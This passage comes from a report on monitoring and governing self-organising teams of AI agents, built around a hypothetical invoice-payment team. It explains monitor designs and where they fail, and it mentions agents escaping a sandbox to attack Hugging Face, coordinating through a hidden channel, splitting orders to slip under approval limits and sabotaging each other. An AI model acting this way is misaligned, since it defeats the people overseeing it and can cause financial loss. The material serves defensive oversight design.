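The 21% is a limit on what the tests can guarantee. The real failure rate would probably be much lower, because a new configuration often differs from a tested one by a single link. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different structures, and found that structure had little effect on the ethical gap. That is some reason to expect similar behaviour in untested teams, at least for that kind of failure. But in the wildfire simulations, success varied greatly with who designed the hierarchy.

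A company could allow for this uncertainty with a safety factor. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a number that reflects how far the simulation may be from reality. The result is zero if the tests found no failures, so the company should multiply the upper bound instead. If it assumes that untested configurations fail at most ten times as often as tested ones, the bound for the team is $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times10\%=2.8\%$. This is lower than 21% only because of the assumed factor of ten, which the company would have to justify.

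### Testing the changes themselves

The surest way to reduce untested work is to allow fewer configurations. Suppose the company lets three agents each switch between two roles and fixes everything else, including the links that go with each role. The team then has $2^3=8$ configurations. About 300 successful runs of each, or 2,400 in total, would put a separate 1% bound on each configuration's failure rate. This works only if software enforces the limits, which OpenAI's package store failed to do. The limits also remove much of the reason for letting a team organise itself.

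A company that wants more flexibility can sample the configurations that the team adopts. It starts the team many times with realistic work, lets it reorganise freely, and records the configuration at a random moment in each run. A formula from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good then estimates the chance that the next recorded configuration will be new. If 60 of 300 recorded configurations appeared only once, that chance is about $60/300$, or 20%. The company can keep sampling until the figure is low enough. But the estimate assumes that live work resembles the simulated work, and a new kind of fraud or a change of supplier could lead the team to configurations that didn't appear in testing.

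Ordinary sampling also tends to miss rare events. If A8 fails on one day in 200, there is a 22% chance that 300 simulated days will include no failures. Testers can instead make A8 fail in 60 runs. If the team copes every time, the testers can be 95% confident that it mishandles no more than about 5% of days when A8 fails. Because A8 rarely fails, those mishandled days would then add at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of bad days.

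The most useful faults to introduce are those that give agents a reason to reorganise, such as an overloaded queue, a lost permission or a teammate that stops replying. Testers should also have A5 object to a payment and see whether the other agents start leaving it out, as Shen's consultancies did with their objectors. Injecting an error can show how far a mistake spreads. Reid and colleagues propose planting one wrong number in a supply-chain team, adding up what it would cost the company, and timing how long a human manager takes to trace it. In a self-organising team, the manager would also have to find out which agent was doing which job when the error passed through.

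Testers can also give agents conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues imagine one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to save cash. When the cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above \$10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of \$9,999. A company could easily recreate this conflict by rewarding A7 for fast payment and A8 for a high bank balance. Fault injection finds only the problems that testers think of, so it can't replace sampling.

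All these methods will miss something, which is a good reason to begin with work the company can undo. The invoice team could first process last year's invoices with a simulated bank. It could then prepare real payments for a person to release, and later make small payments itself to suppliers that have agreed to return any money sent by mistake.

A sandbox counts as reversible only if agents can't get out of it, unlike the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Reid and colleagues warn that close human supervision during a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people step back. If staff clear A8's queue every afternoon, A7 never has a reason to take over payments, and the pilot ends without testing the most important change. The company should therefore reduce supervision and let the queue grow while the payments are still small.

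## Monitoring the structure while the team works

Even a careful pilot leaves most of the invoice team's possible configurations untested, so the company also has to watch the team once it handles real payments. Engineers faced this problem long before language models in organic computing, a field that builds technical systems that adapt and organise themselves. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, proposed a design that lets the parts organise themselves but adds a second layer that reacts when the collective does something unwanted.

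### An observer and a controller

The observer measures the whole collective and condenses the measurements into a few numbers. The controller compares these with a goal that people have set and changes the system's configuration only when they don't match. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) uses the example of a heated room. The heater has its own simple control loop, so the room still gets heat if the observer and controller fail. An invoice team would also carry on if its monitor crashed, but it would be paying suppliers without monitoring, so the company may prefer payments to stop.

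One observer can watch the whole system, or each part can have its own. *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) tests both designs on a simulated road junction without traffic lights, where cars from two directions keep blocking one another. In the central version, the observer adds up the waiting times in each direction, and the controller stops one of the two flows. It directs whole flows because a central controller that directs every car separately can run out of computing capacity as traffic grows. In the distributed version, every car has an observer and a controller that see only the cars right next to it.

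*Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) discusses the same choice for energy systems run by software agents. It also describes a hierarchical version, which gives each part its own observer and controller and adds a second level for the whole system. The invoice team would need that second level. If A3 sends an invoice straight to A6, A3's observer records an ordinary message and A5's observer records little activity, but neither records that the invoice skipped the fraud check. Watching each agent separately can miss harm that may come from a combination of actions that each look normal.

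A controller can influence agents by changing their environment, without giving them orders. Cakar and colleagues mention an earlier robot swarm in which the observer measured unwanted clustering and the controller changed the robots' surroundings to prevent it. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, using a monitor that watches their communication and intervenes in their environment when it detects a rogue agent. In the invoice team, a controller could cap the number of payments per hour instead of telling A7 to go back to approvals.

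Interventions can also backfire. Kantert and colleagues warn that changing a system's configuration can change which configuration works best, and that this coupling can make the system unstable. If a controller sends A7 back to approvals, A8's queue starts growing by ten an hour again, and A7 soon has the same reason to move as before. Kantert and colleagues also concede that good behaviour "cannot be proven" for systems that learn their responses while they run.

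### RiskGate's rule for a single agent

For cars at a junction, waiting time is a reasonable measure of success. Payments can go wrong in more ways. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a general rule for AI agents and a program, RiskGate, that puts it into practice. An agent may take an action $x$ only if

$$S(x)\ \ge\ U(x)+SB(x)+RG(x)+\varepsilon.$$

$S$ estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risks that a single action doesn't reveal.

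| Term | What it covers | How RiskGate estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Normal behaviour | Counts past outcomes, with a correction for small samples |
| $U$ | Drift | Compares recent transactions and tool calls with a reference |
| $SB$ | Unequal treatment | Tests whether one group of customers gets blocked more often than the rest |
| $RG$ | Harmful sequences | Looks for known patterns, such as a large payment split into small ones |

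The drift estimate uses a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_k p(k)\log_2\frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

where $p(k)$ is the recent share of actions of type $k$ and $q(k)$ is the reference share. Suppose 90% of A7's tool calls normally go to the approval system and 10% to the bank, and that the split becomes half and half when A7 starts helping A8. Then $D$ is about 0.74 bits. The threshold in Marín and Chaudhary's examples is 0.085, so RiskGate would notice the move at once. But if A7 started paying a forged bank account with the same mix of tool calls, $D$ wouldn't change at all. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the detector can't see amounts or recipients.

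The check for harmful sequences covers some of these cases. In one example, an attacker attempts five transfers of \$4,800 to the same account, each just below the \$5,000 that would require a second approval. After four transfers, the drift is only 0.002 bits. RiskGate blocks the fifth because of the pattern, but the attacker has already moved \$19,200. Marín and Chaudhary's stated rule requires at least three transfers that together exceed the limit, so the third transfer already met it.

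In practice, RiskGate runs a chain of checks, each of which can block an action but can't lift an earlier block. It sums up the agent's condition in a viability index:

$$VI=0.5\,d_1+0.3\,d_2+0.2\,d_3.$$

Each $d$ is the remaining distance to a limit, as a share of that limit. The limits concern drift, unequal treatment and the stability of RiskGate's own learning. The index runs from 1, where the agent is far from every limit, to −1. If the index falls below 0.3, a controller called Autopilot tightens the thresholds. Autopilot can also stop the agent, but it can never loosen a threshold.

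An average like this can hide one failing part. In a second worked example, an agent that handles loan applications gradually blocks a minority group more often. At application 300 the index is 0.760 and falling by 0.000624 per application, so RiskGate forecasts it will reach zero around application 1,519. But the agent would cross the fairness limit around application 481, and the index would still be 0.63 at application 500. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative because it gives an upper bound on the time left, but a warning based on an upper bound comes late. RiskGate also tracks each limit separately, and those figures are much more useful than the average.

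The way RiskGate learns its thresholds is also questionable. It scores a correct block as 1.5, a correct approval as 0.5, a missed problem as −1 and a false alarm as −2. If $p$ is the chance that an action is harmful, blocking it scores better on average when

$$1.5p-2(1-p)>-p+0.5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 50%. Marín and Chaudhary present these scores as cautious, but they would teach the program to let through a payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent. A company would have to set its own scores, based on what a fraud and a delay each cost.

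Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-alarm rates. Their evidence is the two worked examples, which use assumed numbers, and a comparison with eleven failures of real agents from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They judge that RiskGate covers two of these failures well, eight partly and one poorly. It does poorly on the failure that involves agents collaborating because it keeps a separate record for each agent. Marín and Chaudhary leave teams for future work and suggest treating a team as safe when every member is within its limits, with extra terms for how agents affect one another. The test would depend mostly on those terms, since Agrawal and colleagues' proof shows that a group can lack a safety property that each member has.

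### Ray's model of a monitored team

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a whole team, but mainly to find out how hard its members work. In the model, a designer chooses the number of agents, $n$, and their reward. The agents are identical, learn from rewards and dislike variation in what they earn. Ray suggests that a very low reward could use up an agent's budget and shut it down.

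The designer can't see each agent's effort, only the team's total output with some random error. The variance of that error is $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $G$ grows faster than the team does. Each agent gets a fixed amount plus a bonus $b$ for every unit of measured output. If a unit is worth $q$, the best bonus is

$$b=\frac{q}{1+r\,c\,G(n)\,\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the agents' dislike of variation and $c$ the cost of effort. When measurement gets worse, a bonus depends more on luck, so the designer should lower it.

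The designer can also make the team smaller. Suppose $G(n)$ is proportional to $n^2$, the best team has eight agents, and the best bonus is half of $q$. If $\sigma^2$ then quadruples and the designer keeps all eight agents, the best bonus falls to a fifth of $q$. With four agents, the best bonus stays at half of $q$, and profit is 25% higher than with eight.

Ray's main result is that a designer who can adjust the size of the team needs to change the incentives less when conditions change. The incentives stay exactly constant only if $G$ is a power of $n$, a condition the paper's abstract leaves out. The result also holds when a supervisor agent spends resources to measure output more accurately, and a better supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile.

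Ray's model is purely theoretical, and it covers effort but not harm. A team that worked hard at paying forged invoices would look excellent if its payments counted as output. The model also assumes that a designer sets the team's size, whereas a self-organising team may start new agents by itself. Still, the model gives a company a reason to limit membership when it can no longer measure the team's work well. The links between agents also quickly become harder to monitor as a team grows, because eight agents have 56 possible one-way links and twenty have 380.

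### What to record

The company should log changes to the team's structure as well as the agents' actions. *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* (2017) uses "structure" to mean a system's components and the links between them. Five records are particularly useful.

| Record | Example from the invoice team |
|---|---|
| Role changes | A7 moves from approval to payment at 15:10 |
| New links | A3 sends an invoice straight to A6 for the first time |
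| Assignments and their origin | A2 gives A4 a task that A2 received from A7 |
| Permissions held | A7 can still approve invoices after moving to payment |
| Speed of spread | One agent skips the fraud check at 14:00, and two do at 14:20 |

Agents pass work on, as those under OpenAI's emergent coordinator did, so an agent can influence more agents than those it assigns work to. If each task keeps a record of which agent first issued it, the company can measure this wider influence directly.

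The company should record permissions separately from roles, because a log of roles would show A7 leaving approvals and would suggest that the two jobs were still separate. It should read the permissions from the bank's and the approval system's settings, since an agent may be wrong about its permissions.

The faster a habit spreads between agents, the more often the company has to look for it. If the number of agents skipping the fraud check doubles every 20 minutes, the habit spreads from one agent to all eight in an hour. A company that looks once an hour could find nothing wrong at 14:00 and the whole team skipping the fraud check at 15:00. Fast spread is a reason to find out what is spreading while most of the team still works normally, but it isn't a sign of harm in itself, because useful habits can spread just as quickly.

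The company may not have to watch every agent equally closely. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) examines how to detect breakdowns in the relations between teammates. A central method had to monitor every agent and gave up some accuracy to avoid missing failures. A simpler method, spread across the team, detected every failure without false alarms while monitoring only a few key agents. In a self-organising team, the key agents can change. A8 was the obvious agent to watch until A7 also started making payments, so the company would have to keep checking which agents are key.

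These records cover only the channels the company knows about. OpenAI's agents used a package store as a message board, and a log of official messages would have shown no links between them. If agents seem to coordinate without any recorded messages, that can be weak evidence of a hidden channel, since copies of one model often make the same choice independently.

### Measuring concentration

A simple measure of how far one agent directs the others is the sum of the squared shares of assignments:

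$$H=\sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the share that agent $i$ issues. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. If all eight invoice agents issue equal shares, then

$$H=8\times\left(\tfrac18\right)^2=0.125.$$

If A7 issues 60% and the other seven share the rest equally, then

$$H=0.6^2+7\times\left(\tfrac{0.4}{7}\right)^2\approx0.38.$$

The inverse, $1/H$, is easier to interpret. It is 2.6 for the second team, which means assignments are as concentrated as if 2.6 agents issued equal shares and the rest issued none.

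$H$ needs to be calculated from enough assignments. If eight agents are equally likely to issue each assignment, the average value of $H$ over $N$ assignments is $0.125+0.875/N$. With only ten assignments that is 0.21, so an equal team can look unequal in a quiet hour. The normal value also depends on team size. If 700 agents issued equal shares, $H$ would be about 0.0014. A coordinator that issues 10% of the assignments in that team contributes 0.01 to $H$, which is about seven times the equal-share value but small compared with the 0.125 for an equal team of eight. A company should therefore compare $H$ with $1/n$ rather than use one alarm level for teams of every size.

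High concentration may be harmless, as when A7 spends a morning handing out tasks from a backlog, and serious harm can occur when concentration is low, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which most agents seem to have joined without an assignment. When A7 took over payments, it gave no orders, so $H$ didn't change, and only the record of permissions would have revealed the problem.

### Why most alarms are false

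Suppose the invoice team reconfigures itself 400 times a day and one change in 2,000 is harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. That 1% false-alarm rate is also the default target for RiskGate's drift detector.

The team makes an average of 0.2 harmful changes a day, or one every five days. The monitor catches 0.18 of them a day and also raises about four false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

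$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+399.8\times0.01}=\frac{0.18}{4.178}\approx4.3\%.$$

Staff would have to check about 23 alarms to find one harmful change. They could easily stop taking the alarms seriously before they found a harmful change, and the monitor would still miss about one every 50 days.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms to only 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%, or one false alarm per 2,200 harmless changes.

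Narrowing what the monitor checks is often easier. Suppose only 20 of the 400 daily changes affect who can approve or pay, and all the harmful ones are among them. A monitor that checks only those 20 raises 0.2 false alarms a day, and nearly half of its alarms are real. But the company would miss any harmful change it had wrongly classed as safe, such as a new link that bypasses the fraud check. It could review a random sample of the other changes to test the classification.

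### When change is normal

A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour works best when normal behaviour is stable, but in a self-organising team, an agent's behaviour changes every time it takes a new role. RiskGate's drift measure would react to A7's move into payments, but it might react just as strongly to a move to intake, where A7 could do much less damage.

One remedy is to keep a reference for each role. The monitor would then compare A7 with other payment agents and find that it behaves normally. This prevents the false alarm, but it also suppresses the real alarm, because A7 makes payments exactly as A8 does. A7 differs from A8 in that it approved some of the same invoices earlier in the day.

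Slow changes can also go undetected if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. Suppose it compares each day's concentration with the previous day's and raises an alarm if $H$ rises by more than 0.05. If A7 takes over more of the assignments and $H$ rises by 0.01 a day, it goes from 0.125 to 0.38 in less than four weeks without an alarm. The company should therefore also compare the team with a fixed reference, such as the last configuration that a person approved. This comparison will produce more alarms as the team legitimately moves away from that configuration, so somebody has to update the reference from time to time.

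The company can check for harms it can describe in advance without defining what is normal for the team. For example, software can check whether the agent making each payment also approved the invoice, however often the team has reorganised. This check raises hardly any false alarms if the records are right. Measures of drift, concentration and spread are more useful for problems that nobody has written a rule for, but the company should expect many of the alarms from these measures to be false.

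### Monitors that share the agents' model

A monitor can count assignments without a language model, but it often needs one to judge whether one agent is asking another to break a rule. A monitor that runs on the same model as the team may miss what the agents miss. It may also find their reasons convincing, as Wijk and colleagues' AI analysts often did.

A second monitor could reduce the false alarms if the company investigated only the changes that both monitors flag. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. The table below uses the earlier correlations between models on forecasting questions, 0.679 for copies of one model and 0.396 for different models, and assumes each monitor has the same error rates as before.

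| Second monitor | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4% | 90% |
| Copy of the same model | 2.7 | 6% | 87% |
| Different model | 1.6 | 10% | 85% |
| Fully independent | 0.04 | 80% | 81% |

Monitors' errors may be more or less alike than forecasters' errors, so the middle rows are only illustrations, but they suggest that a company gains little by having a copy of the monitor repeat the check. A different kind of check is more likely to be independent. For example, one monitor could read the agents' messages while a simple program compares the bank's payment records with the approval log.

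A monitor that reads the agents' messages can also be misled by them. If A3 writes that management has suspended the fraud check, a language model monitoring the team may accept the claim, just as the agents matching invoices may. The program that compares the two logs never reads A3's message, so the claim can't mislead it. The company also has to make sure that no agent can edit either log.

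## Which changes need a human, and how the team calls one

A program that compares payments with the approval log finds a bad payment only after the money has gone. To prevent one, the company has to decide in advance which changes the team may make alone and which need a person's approval. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina suggests dividing changes into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Who decides |
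|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mission, values and the agents' right to abstain | People alone |
| 2 | Metrics, governance and audit | The system proposes, and people approve |
| 3 | Coordination parameters, batch sizes and thresholds | The system alone, using A/B tests |

An A/B test runs two versions side by side and keeps the one that does better. In principle, Dochkina holds, people need more control over why the team does something and less over how. The scheme is a theoretical model, and Dochkina leaves a live test to future work.

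### Settings that change who holds power

The third level is too broad. Suppose a person must approve every payment above \$10,000, and the team raises that threshold to \$50,000. No agent has changed its role or gained a permission, but the agents now decide alone on payments that used to need a person's approval. Similarly, if A6 approves invoices in batches and the team raises the batch size from 10 to 200, one careless approval can release 200 payments.

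A/B tests would often favour such changes. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, and the team tries a looser fraud check on 500 invoices. The chance that none of them is fraudulent is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{500}\approx78\%.$$

The looser check would probably look faster and just as safe. Even if a fraud got through, the company might not discover it until weeks after the test.

The right to abstain is also awkward at the first level, because it would let A5 decline to check an invoice for fraud, and no standard at the second level could overrule that refusal. The company can respect the right by blocking any payment that lacks a fraud check, so that if A5 abstains, the invoice waits for another checker.

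What a change does is a better test of whether it needs a human than why or how the team makes it. A person should decide if the change alters which agents can take a consequential action, or which checks come before that action. By this test, the order in which A3 and A4 match invoices is a coordination setting that the team can change on its own, but a person should decide any change to the \$10,000 threshold.

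### Other rules for when to ask

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest that people should renew an agent's authority at set points during its work, such as before it extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or delegates work to outside tools or systems. Their paper is a commentary on one person working with one agent, and they leave larger teams to later research.

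Paying suppliers was always part of the invoice team's task, so A7's move to payments is within the team's scope. It goes beyond scope only if A7 has a task of its own. A company that adopts this rule should therefore write down each agent's scope as well as the team's.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose limits for agents that change software. Each task comes with a goal, a scope, permissions, a budget, and conditions for stopping and handing over. An agent should stop and escalate if it needs unauthorised data, wider permission to make changes, an irreversible step or a larger budget, or if it can't judge a serious risk within its limits. A named person or institution must also accept the remaining risk, and the system needs a way to recover.

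These limits would have caught A7 if it had needed to ask for access to the bank, but probably not if the company had given all eight agents that access on the first day. Wang and Liu present their framework as a theory that still needs testing.

The January 2026 version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as making payments, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves.

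One reviewer couldn't keep up if this applied to every payment. A8 releases 20 payments an hour, and reviewing them at four minutes each would take 80 minutes. IMDA also describes arrangements where a person approves only payments above a set amount, which is more realistic here. But the safety of that arrangement depends on the amount, which Dochkina's scheme would let the team change.

IMDA recommends giving agents a standard procedure for work that follows a regular process, instead of letting them define every step. Much of invoice processing fits that description, so a company should have a good reason to let this team organise itself.

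IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. According to Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, the new version keeps the four-part structure and adds a discussion of systemic risks from multiple agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the update also adds case studies.

### Sorting the invoice team's changes

The company can sort changes by their effect on payments and checks.

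| Automatic | A person approves | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A3 passes half its invoices to A4 | A7 moves from approval to payment | One agent approves and pays the same invoice |
| The team handles urgent invoices first | A ninth agent joins | The team pays an invoice without a fraud check |
| A5 holds a suspicious payment | The threshold for human review rises | An agent edits the logs or grants a permission |
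| An agent asks for a second check | Another agent takes over from A5 | The team changes this table |

Even the reviewer on duty can't allow a "forbidden" change, because a reviewer with a long queue and an urgent request might be tempted to waive the fraud check once. The company can still change the rule, but it should do so away from the live queue, with time to think.

Any change missing from the table should go to a person by default. The software should also classify changes by their permissions and actions rather than by role name, since agents that invent thousands of role names could easily describe a payment job as "queue support".

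A series of automatic changes can add up to a change that needs approval, so the software, like the monitor, should compare each proposed configuration with the last one a person approved.

### When an approver becomes a payer

When A7 moves to payments, it has already approved about 30 of the 60 invoices in the queue. If A7 and A8 then split the queue at random, A7 pays about 15 invoices that it approved itself.

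A rule that no approver may release payments wouldn't prevent this if the software checks only agents' current roles, because A7 is no longer an approver by the time it pays.

The first remedy is to make permissions expire when an agent changes role. When A7 moves to payments, the software withdraws its access to the approval system and gives it temporary access to the bank. This stops A7 from approving a new invoice and then paying it. IMDA notes that permissions can depend on an agent's role or current task, but today's authorisation systems typically have fixed scopes, so the company may have to build this itself.

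Expiry does nothing about the 30 invoices that A7 has already approved. For those, the software has to check the agent's history before each payment. Agent $x$ may pay invoice $i$ only if

$$x\notin\text{Approvers}(i),$$

that is, if $x$ is not among the agents that approved it. A8 would pay the 30 invoices that A7 approved, while A7 started on the 30 that A6 approved. Between them they can still release 40 payments an hour, so the queue disappears in the same 2.4 hours as before. In this case the check costs no time at all.

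The history check works only if agents have lasting identities. If the team shuts down A7 and starts a new agent with A7's memory, the new agent has a clean record. The same happens if A7 starts a subagent and has it make the payment. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which may need a link to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The software could use that link to treat a subagent's payments as A7's own.

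Neither remedy catches a forgery that A7 and A8 both overlook because they are copies of one model.

### What happens when the team calls a person

When an agent attempts a change in the second column, the permission system should automatically block it and send a request to a human. Agents can also ask for help themselves, but they may not do it in time. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, agents asked for a human only after they had sabotaged one another's work.

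A request for a human needs to go to a named person who is on duty, and then to a deputy if that person doesn't respond. DeepMind's whistleblowing agents had a complaint channel, but nobody read it until the run was over.

Some changes may need to go to more than one person. IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a manager who can give agents both approval and payment access must hold both powers, so the company would have separated the duties among its agents but not among its staff. It would be safer for the head of accounts to take A7 off approvals and for the treasurer to give it access to the bank. Wang and Liu describe the same arrangement for software, where a change that affects two independent areas of responsibility takes effect only after both responsible people accept it.

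The reviewers also need the right evidence. Lou and colleagues warn of "oversight decoupling", where people share an agent's picture of the task but have lost effective control over how it acts. A screen showing that every invoice has its approval and that the queue is shrinking would have hidden the problem with A7. The request should show the change itself:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
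| Change | A7 moves from approval to payment from 15:10 to 17:40 |
| Reason | 60 approved invoices are waiting, and the queue grows by ten an hour |
| Permissions | A7 loses access to approvals and gains access to the bank |
| Conflicts | A7 approved 30 of the waiting invoices and can't pay those |
| Side effect | A6's queue will grow by 15 an hour |
| Way back | The configuration that the two managers last approved |

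IMDA advises keeping such requests short and letting people edit a complex plan before they approve it. Here a reviewer could limit the change to one hour or to payments under \$1,000. Software should fill in the numbers from the logs, because A7 might leave out the conflict, either to get its request approved or because it hasn't noticed it.

A request can also go out of date while it waits. If the team makes 400 changes in an eight-hour day, it makes about 13 during a 16-minute wait and 47 during a 56-minute wait. Most of these won't affect the request. But if A6 has failed during the wait, moving A7 would leave no agent to approve invoices. Wang and Liu similarly say that software changes need another check when the facts they depend on have changed. The company's software should check the request again just before the change takes effect, and return it to the reviewer if the effects would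 now be different.

The company should store the roles, links and permissions of the last approved configuration, and practise restoring them, so the team can return to it if the change goes badly. Restoring them won't recover money that A7 has already paid out or erase what agents have written in their memories. It also brings back A8's growing queue, so the reviewer may have to slow down approvals as well.

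Someone must also be able to stop the whole team. Wang and Liu suggest reducing autonomy in steps when something goes wrong, from automatic action to human approval, then to read-only access, and finally to a full stop. In the invoice team, a person would first approve each payment, then limit the agents to reading invoices, and then shut them down. These steps are useful when the cause is unclear, but a person who sees money going to a forged account should shut the team down immediately.

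Any staff member on duty should be able to stop payments, but only the named managers should be able to restart them. The stop should cancel the agents' access at the bank, because a message telling them to stop would work only if every agent obeyed it. Wang and Liu propose a good test of such arrangements. A qualified person who hasn't been involved in the daily work tries to find the current approved version, stop the agents and restore service, while the company measures how long it takes.

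### How many cases one reviewer can handle

A reviewer who needs four minutes per case can handle 15 an hour, but the queue becomes long well before that limit. Suppose cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and the reviewer can handle $\mu=15$. If review times also vary randomly around their average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, the average wait before a review starts is

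$$W=\frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu-\lambda}\text{ hours}.$$

| Cases an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Two more cases an hour raise the wait from 16 minutes to 56. A reviewer who is busy 93% of the time has little spare time to catch up after several cases arrive together or one takes unusually long. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would halve to 8 and 28 minutes.

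These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue may do better. But copies of one model often make the same choice, so their requests may arrive in bursts. If eight agents ask for the same change at once, the last request waits about 28 minutes even if the queue was empty. The software should merge such requests into one case.

When 14 cases arrive an hour, adding a second manager to review cases from the same queue cuts the average wait from 56 minutes to about one. But if both managers must approve every case, each still has to review all 14. At 12 cases an hour, a joint decision takes about 28 minutes on average, including the reviews, compared with 20 for one manager. The company should therefore require two approvals only for changes that affect both managers' areas.

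### What the team does while it waits

Pausing the whole team is simple but wasteful. At 12 cases an hour, an average request takes 20 minutes, including the review. In that time, about ten new invoices would go unread and A8 would release about seven fewer payments. At 14 cases an hour, an average request takes an hour, and A8 would release 20 fewer payments. Pausing the team makes sense only if the current configuration may be doing harm, for example because nobody can explain how an agent got access to the bank.

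Usually the team can continue in its approved configuration and prepare for the change. A7 keeps approving invoices, A8 keeps paying them, and another agent drafts the payments that A7 would release. The company can delete the drafts if the answer is no. A8's queue grows by only three invoices in 20 minutes and ten in an hour.

Refusing by default means that a request lapses if nobody opens it in time, which frees the reviewer for the next one. With 14 cases an hour and a 30-minute limit, about 8% of requests would lapse, and the average wait for the rest would fall from 56 minutes to about 12. The advantage shrinks if agents resend every lapsed request, so the software should limit repeats.

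But automatically refusing an unanswered request is only safe if the request would give agents more power. If A5 asks to keep holding a payment because the bank account looks forged, the team must not release the money just because nobody answered. If A8 has broken down and A7 asks to replace it, a refusal could leave suppliers unpaid for days. Unanswered requests like these should go to the deputy instead of lapsing.

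For the invoice team, the best general rule is to continue with approved, reversible work and to treat a request for new powers as refused if no one approves it within a time limit. Work that can't safely pause, such as fighting a fire, needs substitutes whom people have approved in advance.

### Approval by habit and the loss of speed

A long queue also tempts the reviewer to skim. With 14 cases an hour, cutting the average review from four minutes to two lowers the wait from 56 minutes to less than two. Everyone involved would notice the shorter wait but not the missing scrutiny. Wang and Liu warn that asking people to approve every important action can cause bottlenecks and rubber-stamping. IMDA uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a system too much, especially one that has worked well before.

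The problem wouldn't show up in the reviewer's success rate. Suppose, as before, that each day the team proposes 20 changes to who can approve or pay, and that one in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who approved all of them without reading them would be right 99% of the time.

IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly auditing their work. A company can audit reviewers by mixing harmful test requests, which can't take effect, with the real ones. If a reviewer catches all 20 test requests in a month, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 86% of harmful requests of that kind. The test requests have to look realistic and change often, or the reviewer will only learn to recognise the tests.

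Human review can cancel the speed that made the team attractive, but only if the work has to stop for it. The agents that studied genetic changes in mouse cells finished in 32 minutes, so one 56-minute wait would have taken longer than their whole job. But they were reading data and writing reports, which needs no approval before each step.

In the invoice team, the time human approval takes depends mainly on how many changes need it. Reviewing all 400 changes a day would take almost 27 hours, while reviewing only the 20 that affect approval or payment takes 80 minutes. If those 20 arrive randomly over an eight-hour day and the reviewer has nothing else to review, the average wait before a review starts is less than a minute. A8's queue had been growing for six hours before A7 offered to help, so waiting five minutes for a decision would have made little difference.

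Someone still has to be available to approve changes, which is expensive if the team works through the night. The company could keep the configuration fixed outside office hours, or approve some changes in advance. For example, the two managers could agree that A7 may help with payments for up to two hours whenever more than 40 invoices are waiting, provided that the history check is running and A6 is still approving. The team could then make that change at night without waking anyone. The permission should expire after a few months, so that the managers have to review how the team has used it before renewing it.

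## How the law treats a system that changes after approval

When the two managers let A7 help with payments under set conditions, they approved a change before the team made it. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system can require a new assessment, but it may not if the company planned for the change in the original assessment. How this applies to teams that reorganise themselves is still open to interpretation, because the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

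### When a system counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as the software in a surgical robot, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice team is probably not high-risk, however much money it could lose. The Act's categories mainly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission estimates that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. It also confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents.

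Suppose the company builds a second team to handle job applications. B1 and B2 read the applications, and B3 and B4 score them against the job description. B5 checks whether the scores disadvantage any group, and B6 drafts a shortlist for a recruiter. This team is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job.

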